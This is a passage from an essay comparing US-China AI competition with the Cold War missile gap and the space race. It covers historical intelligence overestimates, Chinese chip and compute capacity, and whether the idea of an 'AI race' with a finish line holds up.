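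The market reacted much less than it had in January 2025. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 1.4 percent on the day after the announcement, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (2026), compared with about 3 percent on the day of the DeepSeek sell-off. The 1.4 percent drop overstates K3's effect, because chip stocks had already been falling. Some of the worst losses were in Asia. Shares in Z.ai, a Chinese competitor of Moonshot, dropped by almost 30 percent in Hong Kong, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one Chinese company's success is a success for China as a whole. K3 was arguably more impressive relative to its American rivals than R1 had been, but investors had already seen a similar Chinese release.

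People again found support in the event for things they already wanted, as McClure, the Senate clerk, had done with the education bill. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) collected three reactions from the first day. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said K3 showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, asked why American companies were spending $1 trillion when Chinese companies spent so much less.

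In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had broken export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop K3. Neither company had publicly addressed the allegation by the end of July. In *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI*, a column republished by ChinaTechNews, Thorbecke (2026) described a revolt in Silicon Valley against the proposed crackdown. Thorbecke called K3 a Sputnik moment but concluded that Americans should be free to use it. The column argued that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage while everyone else went on using the models, and that it could undo progress in talks with Beijing on AI safety.

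## The missile gap and the question of who is ahead

After Sputnik, American officials wanted to know how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. In early 1960, American intelligence agencies expected that by mid-1961 it would have between 140 and 200 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, but it had four. The agencies had already made a similar mistake about Soviet bombers, which led to the mistake about missiles.

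### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955 the Soviet Union held an air display in Moscow, and American attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new bomber that might be able to reach the United States. Air Force intelligence guessed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they flew. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what followed in a chapter of *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983). Bird and Bird reprint the chapter for the CIA in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

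Analysts estimated how many Bison bombers the Moscow factory could make. They knew its floor space from German wartime photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster with practice and that the Soviets would open a second factory. On these assumptions, the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental bombers in four or five years, and the agencies adopted that figure in their joint assessment, the 1956 National Intelligence Estimate. American targeting studies had also found that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to hit all their presumed targets. The two figures seemed to confirm each other, although both rested on guesses about Soviet plans.

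CIA economists under Edward Proctor found the flaw from the aircraft's tail numbers. They saw Bisons with numbers ending in 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 25 to 29. The factory was apparently building bombers in batches of five, rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed, and so making about half as many as the agencies thought. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. Some analysts later wondered whether the same planes had flown past the attachés twice, but nobody confirmed this.

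Sputnik led U.S. intelligence agencies to drop their high forecasts for Soviet bombers and conclude that the Soviets were putting their effort into intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) instead. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

### The forecast of 500 missiles

Eisenhower had asked a group of outside experts, the Security Resources Panel, how to protect civilians in a nuclear war. The panel presented its report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, on 7 November 1957, four days after Sputnik 2. People usually call it the Gaither report, after the panel's first director, H. Rowan Gaither. The report argued that protection depended mainly on the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, which would deter an attack. Its conclusion warned that Soviet missiles might make those bombers "almost completely vulnerable"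 by 1959. The report recommended raising the first American force of ICBMs from 80 to 600 and building fallout shelters across the country.

The panel wrote that it found no evidence "to refute the conclusion that USSR intentions are expansionist". This absence of evidence is a weak basis for a forecast, since relying on it means treating the worst reading of Soviet aims as true until disproved.

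In December the agencies estimated in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) that the Soviet Union would have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It could probably have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. According to a footnote, the analysts had "arbitrarily defined" 500 missiles as a substantial force. They had very little evidence. The Soviets had made only four known launches from their new test range, and two of those had put the Sputniks into orbit. The Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence doubted that a flight test programme for a specific ICBM had even begun.

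The tests then came more slowly than expected. According to a CIA memo of February 1959, analysts had pushed the first date back by six months because they had seen only three more successful long-range firings and one more satellite. That same month, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. In August a panel of American missile experts learned that the Soviets had carried out 25 tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 it had expected by then. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace.

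The agencies accepted this in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a February 1960 estimate since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. They saw no sign of a crash programme, but still forecast that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 and 350 to 450 by mid-1963. The Air Force forecast 640 by mid-1963 and 880 by mid-1964. It disagreed with the others mainly about Soviet motives. Most agencies thought the Soviets wanted enough missiles to deter the United States and perhaps to strike first if war seemed imminent, while the Air Force thought they wanted "decisive military superiority".

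In a later estimate, also published on the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* page, analysts admitted, after what they called an exhaustive re-examination, that nobody had found an operational Soviet launch site outside the test range. They believed the Soviets were producing ICBMs in series because enough time had passed since testing began and most of the tests had gone well.

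### Kennedy and the "years of the gap"

In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy said that the most dangerous years would be 1960 to 1964 and that the Soviets would have "several times as many" missiles as the United States. He offered a formula for mutual deterrence, in which the sum of Soviet striking power, Soviet defences and the vulnerability of American forces must not exceed the sum of American retaliatory power, American defences and Soviet vulnerability. Kennedy called the formula oversimplified and gave no numbers for its six parts, but he concluded that the balance would probably tilt heavily against the United States.

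Kennedy expected the Soviets to use their missiles as a shield while they took over weaker countries through subversion, small wars and blackmail. He thought this was more likely than a surprise attack. He blamed Eisenhower for fitting American defences to the budget.

Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force who hoped to run for president himself, was making a similar case that summer. One of his sources was Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM. Lanphier told CIA director Allen Dulles that the Soviets had tested far more ICBMs than the six the agency had counted. In his *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, Symington recalled that when Dulles asked where the information came from, the answer was "From your own and other elements of the national intelligence system." An investigation found no extra ICBM tests, and the investigators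 suspected that Lanphier's contacts had also counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

Lanphier had noticed that six Soviet tests were too few to support the forecast of 100 working ICBMs by 1959 or 1960, since in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready. He concluded that the test count must be wrong, but the error was in the forecast.

Eisenhower had more reason than the senators to doubt the missile gap. An aide had reviewed the old estimates for him and found out how the bomber gap had disappeared. Eisenhower also knew about the U-2, a spy plane that had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956. When he met Symington on 29 August, he said only that Symington's sources couldn't know everything that senior officials knew. He couldn't reveal his best evidence because it was secret, and his assurances sounded complacent to people who had seen only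 the Air Force's figures.

Kennedy used the issue again in his 1960 campaign. In one speech he quoted General Maxwell Taylor, the former Army chief of staff, on the "missile gap", and also quoted several Republicans who were worried about defence. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, Eisenhower told Congress in January 1961 that the bomber gap "was always a fiction" and that the missile gap seemed to be one too.

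### How the gap closed

By early April 1960, analysts had examined about 95 suspected Soviet ICBM sites, and the only launch site they could confirm was the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 ICBMs would have required as many as 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide. Officers in the Strategic Air Command replied that the missiles were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

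The Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May, which ended the flights over their territory. In August a new American spy satellite, Corona, returned its first film. That mission produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. The pictures were blurrier, but later satellites covered more and more of the places where missiles might be. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had hardly any ICBMs.

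The table gives successive American estimates of how many Soviet ICBMs would be on launchers in mid-1961. The August 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | CIA or most agencies | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | About 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
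| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 10–25 |
| Later count | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In a document published by the Office of the Historian, analysts wrote that their June estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high". On 21 September they replaced it with *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, in which every military service except the Air Force accepted a current strength of 10 to 25 launchers. The analysts also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

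The first Soviet ICBM was powerful, but too cumbersome to deploy widely, and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long. The analysts now believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better design. Meanwhile the Soviet Union was arming quickly for a war closer to home than Americans had imagined, and had built 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe.

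James Schlesinger, writing at the RAND Corporation before he became secretary of defense, thought American analysts had assumed that the Soviets shared their strategic values, an assumption known as mirror-imaging. The United States could reach the Soviet Union only with long-range weapons or from bases abroad, so Americans expected the Soviets to give long-range weapons the same priority. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), Schlesinger traced the American rush to build bombers and ICBMs to a "Pearl Harbor complex".

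### Why the estimates were so high

Analysts had very little data, so they calculated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce. That gives an upper limit, which predicts actual output only if the rival is building as fast as it can. The Gaither panel and the Air Force believed the Soviets were. Missing evidence did little to change their minds, because Soviet secrecy could explain why nobody had seen the missiles they expected.

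Self-interest explains only part of the overestimate. The Air Force had a strong interest in high figures because more Soviet missiles meant more targets, which justified more American bombers and missiles. Convair stood to sell more ICBMs, and Democrats could accuse Eisenhower of neglect. But the CIA did not buy missiles, and its August 1960 estimate was still more than 35 times too high. The Army and Navy, whose estimates were lower, competed with the Air Force for money, so they had a reason to prefer a small Soviet force. The head of naval intelligence had also refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb, which made it easy for others to dismiss the Navy's missile estimate, which turned out to be nearly right.

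Careful people also passed the error on. The Air Force paid for much of RAND's research, and RAND's analysts had seen only forecasts of 500 Soviet missiles. They did not know that the Army and Navy expected as few as 50, so testing their conclusions against an attack with 150 or 250 seemed cautious to them.

### Mistaken sprints

In 2022, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who both study catastrophic risks, applied the missile gap to new technologies in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* describes two *mistaken sprints*, in which American experts hurried to build a weapon because they wrongly thought a rival was ahead or close behind. The first was the atomic bomb. Many of its scientists feared a Nazi bomb, but Hitler had decided in June 1942 not to sprint for one. The second was the ICBM. Belfield and Ruhl argue that better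 intelligence might have delayed both weapons. They add that some of the people involved, including Albert Einstein and Daniel Ellsberg, later called their part in these sprints the greatest mistake of their lives.

Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, says in the article that the 1961 estimate gave the Soviets exactly four ICBMs against about 40 American ones. The declassified September text lists 10 to 25 launchers, so his figure matches the later count rather than the estimate. The United States was ahead either way. It is harder to say how much the false gap sped up the arms race, because the United States was already developing ICBMs before Sputnik and the Soviets had tested one first.

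The bomb is a less convincing example of a mistake. Belfield and Ruhl say the scientists were "surely right" to push for it in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. A sprint can be reasonable at the time even if it rests on a false belief. The missile gap is a better warning because some of the government's own analysts had lower figures, which many of the people arguing for more missiles never saw.

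Belfield and Ruhl criticised "frothier warnings" in Washington of an AI gap with China. They pointed out that the United States and its allies dominated chip supply, influential research and the competition for talent. They wanted policymakers to gather more intelligence about China and assess it calmly, which policymakers could do while still worrying a good deal about China.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, has also warned that assessments of Chinese AI could repeat the error of the missile gap. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* (2023), he described himself as the only senior officer to have set up and led two Defense Department organisations for using AI, Project Maven and the Joint AI Center. His warning is worth taking seriously because he spent years pushing the American armed forces to adopt more AI and comes from the service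 that overestimated Soviet missiles most.

### Where China stands in AI

Eric Schmidt had expected China to be ahead by 2025, and Amy Webb thought in 2019 that it was already outspending the United States. In a 2026 Pew survey, 36 percent of Americans said China was more advanced in AI, and 12 percent said the United States was. Most measures from 2025 and 2026 put the United States ahead, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the measure.

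The American lead is smallest in models. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. The gap changes with every release, and for a while that summer it was narrower. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about five weeks after Anthropic put Fable 5, a rival model, on general sale. The anonymous website *US vs China*, citing Stanford's AI Index for 2026, reports that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7 percentage points apart, compared with between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. Differences in scores don't translate neatly into months, because a few points can be easy or very hard to gain.

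The American lead is much larger in computing power. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Horinger had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

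Memory is a large part of Huawei's problem. AI chips need a fast kind called high-bandwidth memory. In another analysis, Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia would have 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories produce more. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that Huawei would produce about half a percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1 percent as much in 2028, so China would still be far behind even though its memory shortage had eased considerably.

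The claim that China was outspending the United States on AI looks wrong, at least for private investment. Stanford's 2025 AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. These figures leave out government funds, which matter more in China, and what large companies spend on AI from their own revenue.

A Chinese lead is easiest to find in adoption, as the popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter suggests. But developers who shop around for models are an unusual group, and their choices tell us little about how many factories, hospitals and offices use AI in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not trying to achieve AGI. If he is right, comparing frontier models measures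 China against a goal its leaders don't have.

Khrushchev's boasts helped convince Americans that there was a missile gap, but eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that leading figures in Chinese AI were playing down hopes of overtaking the United States. They may have been emphasizing their shortage of chips partly to make the case for getting more.

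### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Until 1959 American analysts concentrated on the total number of missiles. They then realised that a missile without a launcher and crew was not much of a threat, and by 1961 they agreed that they wanted to count launchers ready to fire.

Nobody has found an equally good unit for AI. Analysts often convert chips into the equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia chip, by dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. But peak speed doesn't measure how well a chip works in practice. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI found that Chinese hardware was catching up on paper, but its software remained unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they could get them, for at least the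 next few years.

Estimates of Huawei's production differ for much the same reason as estimates of Bisons did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei making less than half as much as Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that if SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, gave all its advanced capacity to Huawei's AI processors, it could make tens of millions of the silicon pieces inside them each year. It concludes that Huawei is on course to supply a large domestic market. SemiAnalysis' figure measures factory capacity, as the Air Force's calculations from floor space did, and the silicon is of limited use without enough memory. The Council's figure is also politically useful, because it supports an argument for keeping export controls.

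Even a perfect count of Huawei's chips would not give China's total, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia's. In March 2025 Epoch AI's list of large computing clusters contained the equivalent of about 850,000 H100s in the United States and 110,000 in China, according to *US vs China*. That ratio of nearly 8 to 1 is far smaller than the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's. The list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. ChinaTalk argues that the American government cannot know how China is using computing power unless it makes sellers identify their customers.

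Models are even harder to observe. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it can't show what the models trained there can do. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, points out that China has models it has not released, so the true gap may be smaller or larger than it appears. American companies hold models back as well. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake advances in AI fairly easily and lead its rivals to spend a fortune trying to match them.

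During the missile gap debate, no American had seen a Soviet ICBM up close, but today anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek's R1 and test it. Even if a company publishes only its most flattering benchmark results, outsiders can run their own tests on any model it has released. Claims about China's best public models are therefore much easier to check than claims about its chips or military systems.

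### When estimates are too low

The missile gap comparison works better against the claim that China is ahead than against the claim that China is close. In 1961 the Soviet Union had about a tenth as many ICBMs as the United States. Chinese models have sometimes been within weeks or months of the best American ones, so warnings that China was close had a basis in fact. China also has abundant energy for data centres, while shortages of power limit how quickly American companies can build them.

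The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months also means little in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb new AI. The country with the slightly worse model could still have the better-equipped army.

Intelligence can also underestimate a rival. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* uses Sputnik and DeepSeek to argue that governments may not see a rival's breakthrough coming. Many Americans had underrated Chinese AI companies until DeepSeek released R1.

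American estimates of Soviet missiles also went from too high to too low. In *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the CIA describes a general tendency in the 1960s to underestimate future Soviet forces. Analysts had not recognised how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile numbers. An official who distrusted every high estimate because of the missile gap would have been wrong again within a few years.

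## The arms race and the space race: whether AI is a contest one side wins

Counting chips and comparing models can show who is ahead in AI, but not how much the lead matters. A small lead matters a great deal near the end of a running race, but much less in sales, where customers can go elsewhere next year. American officials have mostly described AI as a contest like the running race.

### What the two comparisons claim

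James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, dates the idea of an arms race to the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European competitors were building powerful warships. The idea came back in the 1930s with German rearmament, and again in the 1950s with nuclear weapons. None of these contests would have ended with a final ship or missile. A country in an arms race can be content with a tie, because matching a rival may be enough to deter an attack.

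Comparing AI to the space race adds the ideas of a finish line and national prestige. In *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, Barnhart (2022) writes that a country has prestige if "everyone thinks that everyone thinks" it has some admired quality. To win prestige, an achievement must therefore be hard to match, attract attention and make sense to non-experts, so a secret Moon landing would not have worked. Prestige is also zero-sum, since nobody admires a country for something that every country can do. At the height of the space race, the United States spent more than 4 percent of its federal budget on space and technology.

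The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, and put the first man into orbit in April 1961. Kennedy proposed a Moon landing the following month. The Moon was not an obvious finish line, since the Soviet Union would have won a race to either of the earlier goals.

### Two official finish lines

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War. The proposal comes first in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The Commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX Rating", which puts an order ahead of other defence orders.

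The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, and added that they would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first standard and fall well short of the second, so the definition doesn't set a clear finish line. The recommendation also doesn't mention any Chinese project to build AGI. Belfield and Ruhl count the original Manhattan Project as a mistaken sprint because Germany had decided not to rush to build a bomb, which makes it an awkward precedent for a programme whose rationale depends on a rival. The following February, Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners and reported a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China.

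The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". The White House's web page *America's AI Action Plan* calls the plan a "roadmap to win the race". The plan's introduction, reproduced in the Center for a New American Security's annotated edition, *Noteworthy* (2025), says the United States and its allies must win this race "just like we won the space race". It also says the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

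Having the largest ecosystem is a different goal from building AGI. At least on paper, a country either has AGI or does not, but it can have the largest ecosystem one year and the second largest the next. A country could also reach AGI first and still lose most of the world's customers to a cheaper product.

Vivek Chilukuri, one of the CNAS commentators, also pointed out that the administration wants "dominance" but needs allies to build on American technology, and allies who worry about depending on the United States may not want to be dominated. The United States would face another problem even if China had no AI industry. The administration wrote that the main obstacle to using AI fully was slow adoption by large, established organisations, especially in sectors such as health care.

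Officials also kept using the older comparison, the arms race. *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (Brookings, 2026), a June episode of the podcast *The Beijing Brief*, played a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

### Whether "arms race" is the right name

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once, caused by their rivalry and not by politics at home. Normal growth was 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race was above 10 percent and sometimes as high as 25.

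In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) applied this definition to AI and concluded that there was no arms race. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent. At that share, AI spending would have to grow about sixfold in one year to raise the defence budget's growth from 5 percent to 10 percent.

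The figures are rough, and some scholars define arms races without any numerical threshold. Private spending is a larger difficulty. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, not far below the Pentagon's 2020 budget. Scharre argued in 2021 that private investment made the label fit even worse, since most of it did not go into weapons. His argument works if the data centres mainly run office software. But if they are also how a country gets AGI, and AGI decides wars, then building them is the arms build-up. Wallace's definition can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what AI will be able to do.

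Wallace also required that the rivalry between countries cause the spending. Kyle Chan told *The Beijing Brief* that a race among American companies to reach AGI first was driving their enormous spending on computing power. If China gave up on AI, OpenAI would still have to compete with Google and Anthropic. The two governments respond to each other more directly over chips. The United States restricts chip sales to China, which gives Chinese policymakers a reason to build a supply chain that doesn't depend on Americans.

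"Arms race" fits military AI better. Scharre describes a possible "arms race in speed", using the term as biologists do for predators and prey that keep evolving in response to each other. If one army speeds up by letting machines make more of its decisions, its rivals may have to do the same. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Neither side would gain a lasting advantage, and both could end up with wars that their leaders can't control. Automated trading already causes a similar problem on stock exchanges, where it can make prices collapse within moments. Regulators can halt all trading when that happens, but nobody can force rival armies to stop.

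### Testing the fit

The table compares AI with both Cold War contests.

| Feature | Nuclear arms race | Space race | American and Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rivals build | Weapons | Rockets and spacecraft | A general-purpose technology with military uses |
| Who builds it | Governments and their contractors | Governments and their contractors | Mostly private companies |
| Trade between the rivals | Little | Little | Extensive, with growing restrictions |
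| Knowledge | Secret, but spies stole some of it | Largely secret on the Soviet side | Companies publish, copy and steal a great deal |
| Finish line | None | The Moon, from 1961 | None that everyone accepts |
| Number of contests | Mainly one | Several firsts, then mainly one | Several |

#### Weapon or general-purpose technology

In 2018 Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding warned in *Foreign Affairs* against zero-sum thinking about American and Chinese AI. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) described AI as a bundle of technologies that did everything from recognising objects to composing symphonies, and said it was unclear what winning would mean. Pascal and Hwang wanted the United States to lead, but distinguished leading from winning. Their argument about definitions has held up better than their forecast that AI would improve warfare only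 incrementally for the foreseeable future. By 2026 both Russia and Ukraine had drones that could identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

The stakes can be high even if AI is a general-purpose technology. Scharre compares it to industrialisation. In 1790 Europe had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent and China 6 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. No weapon of the period changed the balance of power as much as industrialisation did. But the change took more than a century, several European countries gained from it, and much of the benefit went to countries that used the new machines widely, whether or not they had invented them.

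#### Private companies and shared markets

The Pentagon could order a missile and keep it, but AI companies want to sell their products to as many people as possible, often including people in the rival country. Lewis thinks revenue and market share are the best measures of success in AI, because dozens of companies are competing for profit. Even in China, where state planning matters more, private companies do much of the spending. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

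Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019) pointed to papers that Chinese and American researchers had written together, and to the Chinese company Baidu's membership in an American-based consortium on AI safety. The two economies still depended on each other after years of export controls. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. It's hard to imagine Eisenhower approving the sale of missile engines to the Soviet Union. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, told *The Beijing Brief* that some American companies used Chinese models, despite feeling uncomfortable about it, because the models cost 5 percent as much as American ones.

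This is a real difference from the Cold War, but it doesn't rule out an arms race. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before 1914 while competing to build battleships.

#### Secrets that do not last

A lead in AI is worth less if rivals can quickly copy the leader's work. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that racing ahead can even help competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it revealed little about its methods, but competitors learned that a reasoning model could work and was worth building. DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later.

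Companies also copy each other through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

Arbel and Tokson admit that some technologies have stayed exclusive for decades. Their examples are stealth aircraft and the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the most advanced chips. Both require huge factories and skills that people learn only by doing the work, not by reading papers. AI hardware depends on these chip-printing machines, so a country might keep its lead in chips for years even if it loses its lead in ideas within months.

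The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for just four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz's review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, describes Toby Ord's study of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that even with security as tight as the wartime bomb laboratory's, key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

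#### No tape to break

Hundreds of millions of people could watch the Moon landing and know what had happened. Edelman doubts that the arrival of AGI will be as obvious. He told *The Beijing Brief* that nobody would get "some big memo", and that one could argue a form of AGI already existed. If he is right, American officials could announce a victory that Chinese officials would have no reason to accept.

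The lack of a clear finish also matters for prestige. AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol met Barnhart's conditions well because anyone could see who had won, but a slightly higher score on a programming test does not meet them. Prestige fades when others repeat the achievement, so an AI company's success may impress the world for only a few months. Governments may still spend heavily on AI to look modern and powerful, and to that extent the space race is a good comparison.

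#### Several contests

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre list five races between the United States and China. In the first four, the countries compete to innovate, to use AI in national security, to use it across the economy while managing the disruption, and to shape the technology the rest of the world adopts. They call the fifth a "race to the bottom" that no country should want to win. They thought the United States might have a narrow lead in the sprint for AGI and a much less secure position in the others.

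In January 2026, Colin Kahl predicted in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* that American companies would lead in the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper models and put AI into machines and factories. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of the limits on their industry and partly because of what Beijing wants.

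A country can still lose something important in a contest without a finish line. Edelman thinks the United States lost the race for 5G mobile networks because it came to rely on foreign equipment, even though it built the networks at home. Many people also expect that winning the contest for AGI would settle all the others, in which case it would matter little that the contests are separate.

#### What an imperfect comparison is good for

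Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even where it doesn't resemble AI. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. A study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The lesson for AI is that a rival is unlikely to sign an agreement that keeps it in second place, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to win first and negotiate afterwards.

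### If the first country to reach AGI kept its lead

American Affairs describes a common American belief that AGI will speed up progress towards superintelligence and give the first company or country to build it decisive economic and military advantages. If that belief is correct, most of the differences above stop mattering. AI would still be a general-purpose technology built by private companies, but the contest would have something like a finish line, and finishing second could be a disaster.

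The argument needs several things to be true:

1. AI improves so fast that a rival a few months behind cannot catch up.
2. The rival cannot copy or steal enough to close the gap.
3. The leader can turn better AI into usable power before the rival does.
4. That power is enough to overcome a country with nuclear weapons.
5. The leader stays in control of its own AI.

The expectation that AI will improve fast has the most support from events. The usual reason for it is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. An early form of this had begun by late 2026, when AI was writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research. Arbel and Tokson doubt that recursive self-improvement would produce a lasting lead. They expect diminishing returns, because developers have so far had to multiply their computing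 power to get each gain of the same size. They also expect that shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader, and that a rival would begin improving its own AI in the same way.

A delay matters more when AI improves faster. Suppose that two countries' AI improves at the same rate and one is six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is always 64 times as capable. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the argument works only if growth is extremely fast or the rival improves more slowly. A rival might well improve more slowly if it had far fewer chips. This makes a lasting American lead more plausible than a lasting Chinese one, which weakens the argument as a warning that the United States is about to lose.

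Leads in released models have not lasted, because copying has been too easy. A company that kept its best models to itself would be harder to copy, though Arbel and Tokson think many American AI companies could not keep out skilled government hackers.

The military part of the argument is weaker. The political scientist James Fearon examines it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, somebody still has to build factories, settle thousands of small decisions and train soldiers to use the swarm, and rivals can use that time to respond.

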